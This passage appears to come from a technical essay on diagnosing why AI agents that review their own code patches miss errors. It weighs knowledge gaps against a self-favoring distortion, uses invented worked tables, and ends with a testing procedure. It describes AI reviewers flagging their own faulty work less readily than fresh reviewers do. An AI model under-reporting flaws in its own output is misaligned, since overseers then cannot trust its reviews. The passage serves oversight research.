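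Models that lacked facts needed to get them from an outside source. One small model answered 5.0% of hard factual questions correctly. Notes built from its own training examples raised that to 6.3%, while retrieved passages raised it to 72.0%. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) found a smaller difference. Extra reasoning and majority voting each fixed less than 7% of the questions that four small models always got wrong, but background knowledge fixed 20% of them on a medical exam. The models still got most of these questions wrong whatever the researchers tried.

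Some remedies act on both causes. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, a stronger model rescued the most failures of every kind, because it replaced the agent instead of repairing it. An outside reviewer also acts on both causes, since it didn't write the work and has different knowledge. A developer can separate the two effects by also testing the same model in a fresh context. Suppose self-review catches 30 of 100 errors, the same model in a fresh context catches 50, and a different model catches 60. The fresh context accounts for 20 of the 30 extra catches, and the different model adds only 10. Without the fresh-context test, the developer would attribute all 30 to the different model.

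Removing one cause can also expose the other, as when Mahbub and Feng made two answers alike in style and the judges chose the one they agreed with. The distortion is still worth removing, but the first diagnosis is out of date once the first remedy is working.

### Measuring the cause with few known answers

The third premise is difficult because measuring d requires confirmed errors, and teams with few of them are likely to be the ones relying on self-review. Roytburg and colleagues' matched-error control also requires known answers.

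Comparing two kinds of review takes fewer labels than measuring either one alone. Suppose a model reviews 400 patches in its own turn and again in a fresh context, and the verdicts differ on 30. The other 370 add the same number of caught errors and false alarms to both reviews, so an expert only has to check the 30. Suppose the model flagged 27 of these only in the fresh context, and 24 of them are faulty. It flagged the other 3 only in its own turn, and 1 of them is faulty. The fresh context then catches 23 more errors and raises one more false alarm.

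This measures the gain from changing the context, but not d, because nobody has looked for the errors that both reviews missed. The expert can estimate how many there are by labeling a random sample of patches that passed both reviews. If a sample of 60 contains no errors, the error rate among such patches is probably below 5%.

A single small trial can still mislead. In Song's experiment, the fresh session's combined score for precision and recall was 37.2% in the first run but 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two, all on the same 30 pieces of work.

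Planting errors is an easy way to get known answers, but the results may not carry over to real work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had 12 models review computer code that describes hardware. They missed 28 of 504 bugs that language models had introduced while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 bugs that the researchers had planted in the same designs. The difference was larger in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested a system for answering questions from a database. Checks by a model judge withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, while the full scoring system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself. Even 43.7% is unimpressive, because the system also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls.

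*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) is more reassuring about planted bugs. It found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its planted bugs from natural ones, and the pattern in its results reappeared on a second benchmark. But the second benchmark also used synthetic bugs, and planted bugs that look natural may still be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers and reports as its most important limitation that it is unknown how planted errors relate to natural ones.

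The main danger when choosing a remedy is that easy planted errors exaggerate the distortion, as they did in Tsui's experiments. Wherever it can, a team should therefore base its diagnosis on the agent's own mistakes, such as approved patches that somebody later had to repair.

Using real work also helps with the objection that a model may behave differently in a test. It may review more carefully than usual or, as Khullar and colleagues warn, infer that the action it is rating isn't its own. If the agent writes and reviews its patches as usual, and the team later shows the same patches to the model in a fresh context, the own-turn verdicts come from ordinary work. The fresh review might still look like a test. If that makes the model more careful, d will be too high and r too low, and the team will overestimate the distortion. Making the fresh review part of the normal process reduces this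 risk.

### Whether acting on the diagnosis pays

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how finely a team tries to diagnose. Jin and colleagues tried choosing a change for each task, based on either the task's text or a predicted type of failure. These methods succeeded on 39.4% and 40.1% of tasks, compared with 45.3% for one fixed setup. Reacting to failures as they happened didn't help much either, because 89% of the failures that remained after error feedback left no visible sign.

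Choosing once for each benchmark worked better. The researchers ran a small model and a stronger one on 20 labeled tasks, and used the stronger model for the whole benchmark only if it scored higher on those tasks. This gave an average score of 57.4, compared with 53.5 for always using the stronger model, and cost 36% less. The stronger model was worse on some of the benchmarks, and 20 tasks were often enough to show this.

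For code review, this suggests diagnosing each kind of work, such as database changes, rather than each patch. In 59.7% of the comparisons, no single change the researchers tested turned a failure into a success, so even a correct diagnosis may point to a remedy that doesn't work.

### The case for skipping the diagnosis

Some remedies take less work than diagnosing whether they are needed. A fresh context takes one extra session, and running the tests a project already has takes a little computing time. A team could adopt both in an afternoon instead of spending weeks collecting labels to find out which one it needed. Since the catch rate is d × r, improving both factors raises it by more than the sum of the separate improvements. Khullar and colleagues describe the failures they found as relatively easy to avoid by moving the work to a new context.

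This argument is right about cheap remedies, and the pilot by Jin and colleagues supports it. Returning error messages to the model and allowing a few retries added almost nothing to typical computing costs and never lowered a score by five points or more. Using 20 labeled tasks to decide whether to turn this feedback on was no better than always leaving it on. The pilot was useful for choosing the model, where the wrong decision was expensive. Diagnosis should therefore guide the use of expensive remedies, such as expert reviewers, a stronger model for every review, or a large new set of tests.

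Suppose a diagnosis takes 20 hours of expert time and the remedy under consideration takes 500 hours a year. If the diagnosis has more than a 4% chance of preventing the adoption of a useless remedy, it will, on average, save more time in the first year than it takes.

Easy remedies can still do harm. Telling a reviewer to be stricter takes one sentence, but whether it helps depends on how strict the reviewer already is. Dong and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of five models to make them more likely to use a tool. The two that already used it too readily lost 2.2 and 3.8 points of accuracy. Of the three that had been too cautious, two gained half a point or less, and the third overshot and lost 3.2 points.

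False alarms also accumulate when every check can block a patch. If three checks each wrongly reject 10% of sound patches, independently of one another, together they reject about 27%. A team can skip the diagnosis for remedies that take little effort, but it still needs to check how they affect sound work.

### An invented example with 200 faulty patches

Suppose a team has 200 patches that its agent wrote and that later proved faulty. The same model reviews all of them four times, with and without a fresh context and with and without the results of a new set of tests. The numbers are invented:

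| Review | Faulty patches flagged | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Own turn | 60 | 30% |
| Fresh context | 80 | 40% |
| Own turn, with tests | 96 | 48% |
| Fresh context, with tests | 128 | 64% |

If the fresh context removes all the distortion, d without tests is 80 ÷ 200 = 0.4, and r is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. With tests, d rises to 128 ÷ 200 = 0.64, while r is still 96 ÷ 128 = 0.75. The tests help the reviewer find more errors but don't make it more likely to report an error it has found in its own work.

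This way of finding r assumes that every patch flagged in the model's own turn was also flagged in the fresh context. If 10 of the 60 weren't, r is only 50 ÷ 80 = 0.63, so the team has to keep the verdict on each patch, not just the totals.

Each remedy adds more catches when the other is already in place. The fresh context adds 20 catches alone, but 32 if the reviewer already has the tests. The tests add 36 alone, but 48 if the review is already in a fresh context. Together they add 68, which is 12 more than the sum of their separate gains. A team that tried only the fresh context and gave up on it after gaining 20 catches would underestimate how much it could add once the reviewer had the tests.

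The multiplication applies to remedies that improve different factors. Two remedies for the same problem may partly replace each other. In one experiment by Jin and colleagues, an 18-word instruction to give the shortest possible answer raised a model's score on reading questions by 66.2 points in a bare setup. The same instruction added only 2.2 points with a harness that already enforced short answers and returned errors.

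The example so far includes only the 200 faulty patches, so it can't be used to compare how often each remedy flags sound ones. Suppose the team handles 1,000 patches a month, of which 100 are faulty, and the fresh context also raises the share of sound patches flagged from 5% to 15%. The team then catches 10 more errors a month but gets 90 more false alarms. If the tests leave false alarms unchanged, they catch 18 more errors a month without that drawback.

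Real reviewers can fail this way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They varied how much detail each recommendation gave about the checking behind it, but kept the evidence the same. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail. But as the description of the checking grew longer, one model went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%. That model would have scored nearly perfectly on a test with only bad recommendations.

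False alarms need checking too. Song's scoring counted any complaint that didn't match a planted error as false, even if it correctly identified another defect.

### The costs of a wrong diagnosis

A team can mistake a knowledge gap for distortion, or distortion for a knowledge gap. For 200 faulty patches, the most that each choice could gain is:

| True situation | Team's mistaken diagnosis | Chosen remedy gains at most | Right remedy gains at most |
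|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly a gap (d = 0.4, r = 0.75) | Distortion | 20 | 90 |
| Mostly distortion (d = 0.9, r = 0.4) | Knowledge gap | 8 | 108 |

Mistaking a gap for distortion costs little money, because a fresh context is cheap. The harm comes from the errors the review still misses, and it grows if the team believes the review is fixed and checks the agent's approvals less closely.

Mistaking distortion for a gap wastes more money, but the remedy may work anyway. Suppose the team hires an outside reviewer that is no better informed than the agent, with d = 0.9. That reviewer flags 180 of the 200 faulty patches, compared with 72 under self-review, because it didn't write them. The team then keeps paying for knowledge it didn't need, when a fresh context could have been enough. If the team instead gives the agent extra documents in the same session, it catches at most the 8 additional patches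 shown in the table, unless the documents also make the agent more willing to report what it finds.

Mistaking a gap for distortion is usually worse than the reverse when a missed error can't be undone. But if errors are easy to fix, the larger risk may be paying for expertise that adds little.

### An order of tests and choices

A team with few known answers could proceed as follows:

1. Move the review to a fresh context. Include the original request, but leave out the author's account of why the work is correct. Run the existing tests, and let a failure that the patch caused block it whatever the reviewer thinks.
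2. For a few weeks, also record the verdicts the agent gives in its own turn. Have an expert check the patches on which the two reviews disagree. This shows how many errors the fresh context catches and how many false alarms it adds.
3. Have the expert label a random sample of the patches that passed. If very few are faulty and a missed error would do little harm, stop there, because an expensive remedy has little left to gain.
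4. For each faulty patch in the sample, find out what the reviewer needed. In the customer-list story, first ask whether the function depends on the order of the rows. If that question is enough to expose the bug, rewrite the review instructions. If it isn't, tell the reviewer that the library call returns rows in no particular order. If the reviewer now objects, it needs documentation or a test that makes the real call. If it still approves, the team needs a stronger reviewer or a person. Try the same questions on a few sound patches, in case they only make the reviewer suspicious.
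5. Before paying for a new reviewer, try it on about 20 labeled patches from each important kind of work, including sound ones. Twenty patches can reveal a large difference but not a small one. Choose by measured accuracy before variety, since Gorbett and colleagues found that a different model family did little by itself to reduce shared errors. Their check with pairs of opposite claims can rule out some bad reviewers without any labels.
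6. Measure again after each expensive change, and whenever the model changes. Jin and colleagues took instructions optimized for a small model and gave them to a stronger one. Its score on a set of reading questions fell from 62.0% to 13.6%, mostly because the instructions made it put a worksheet where the answer should have been.
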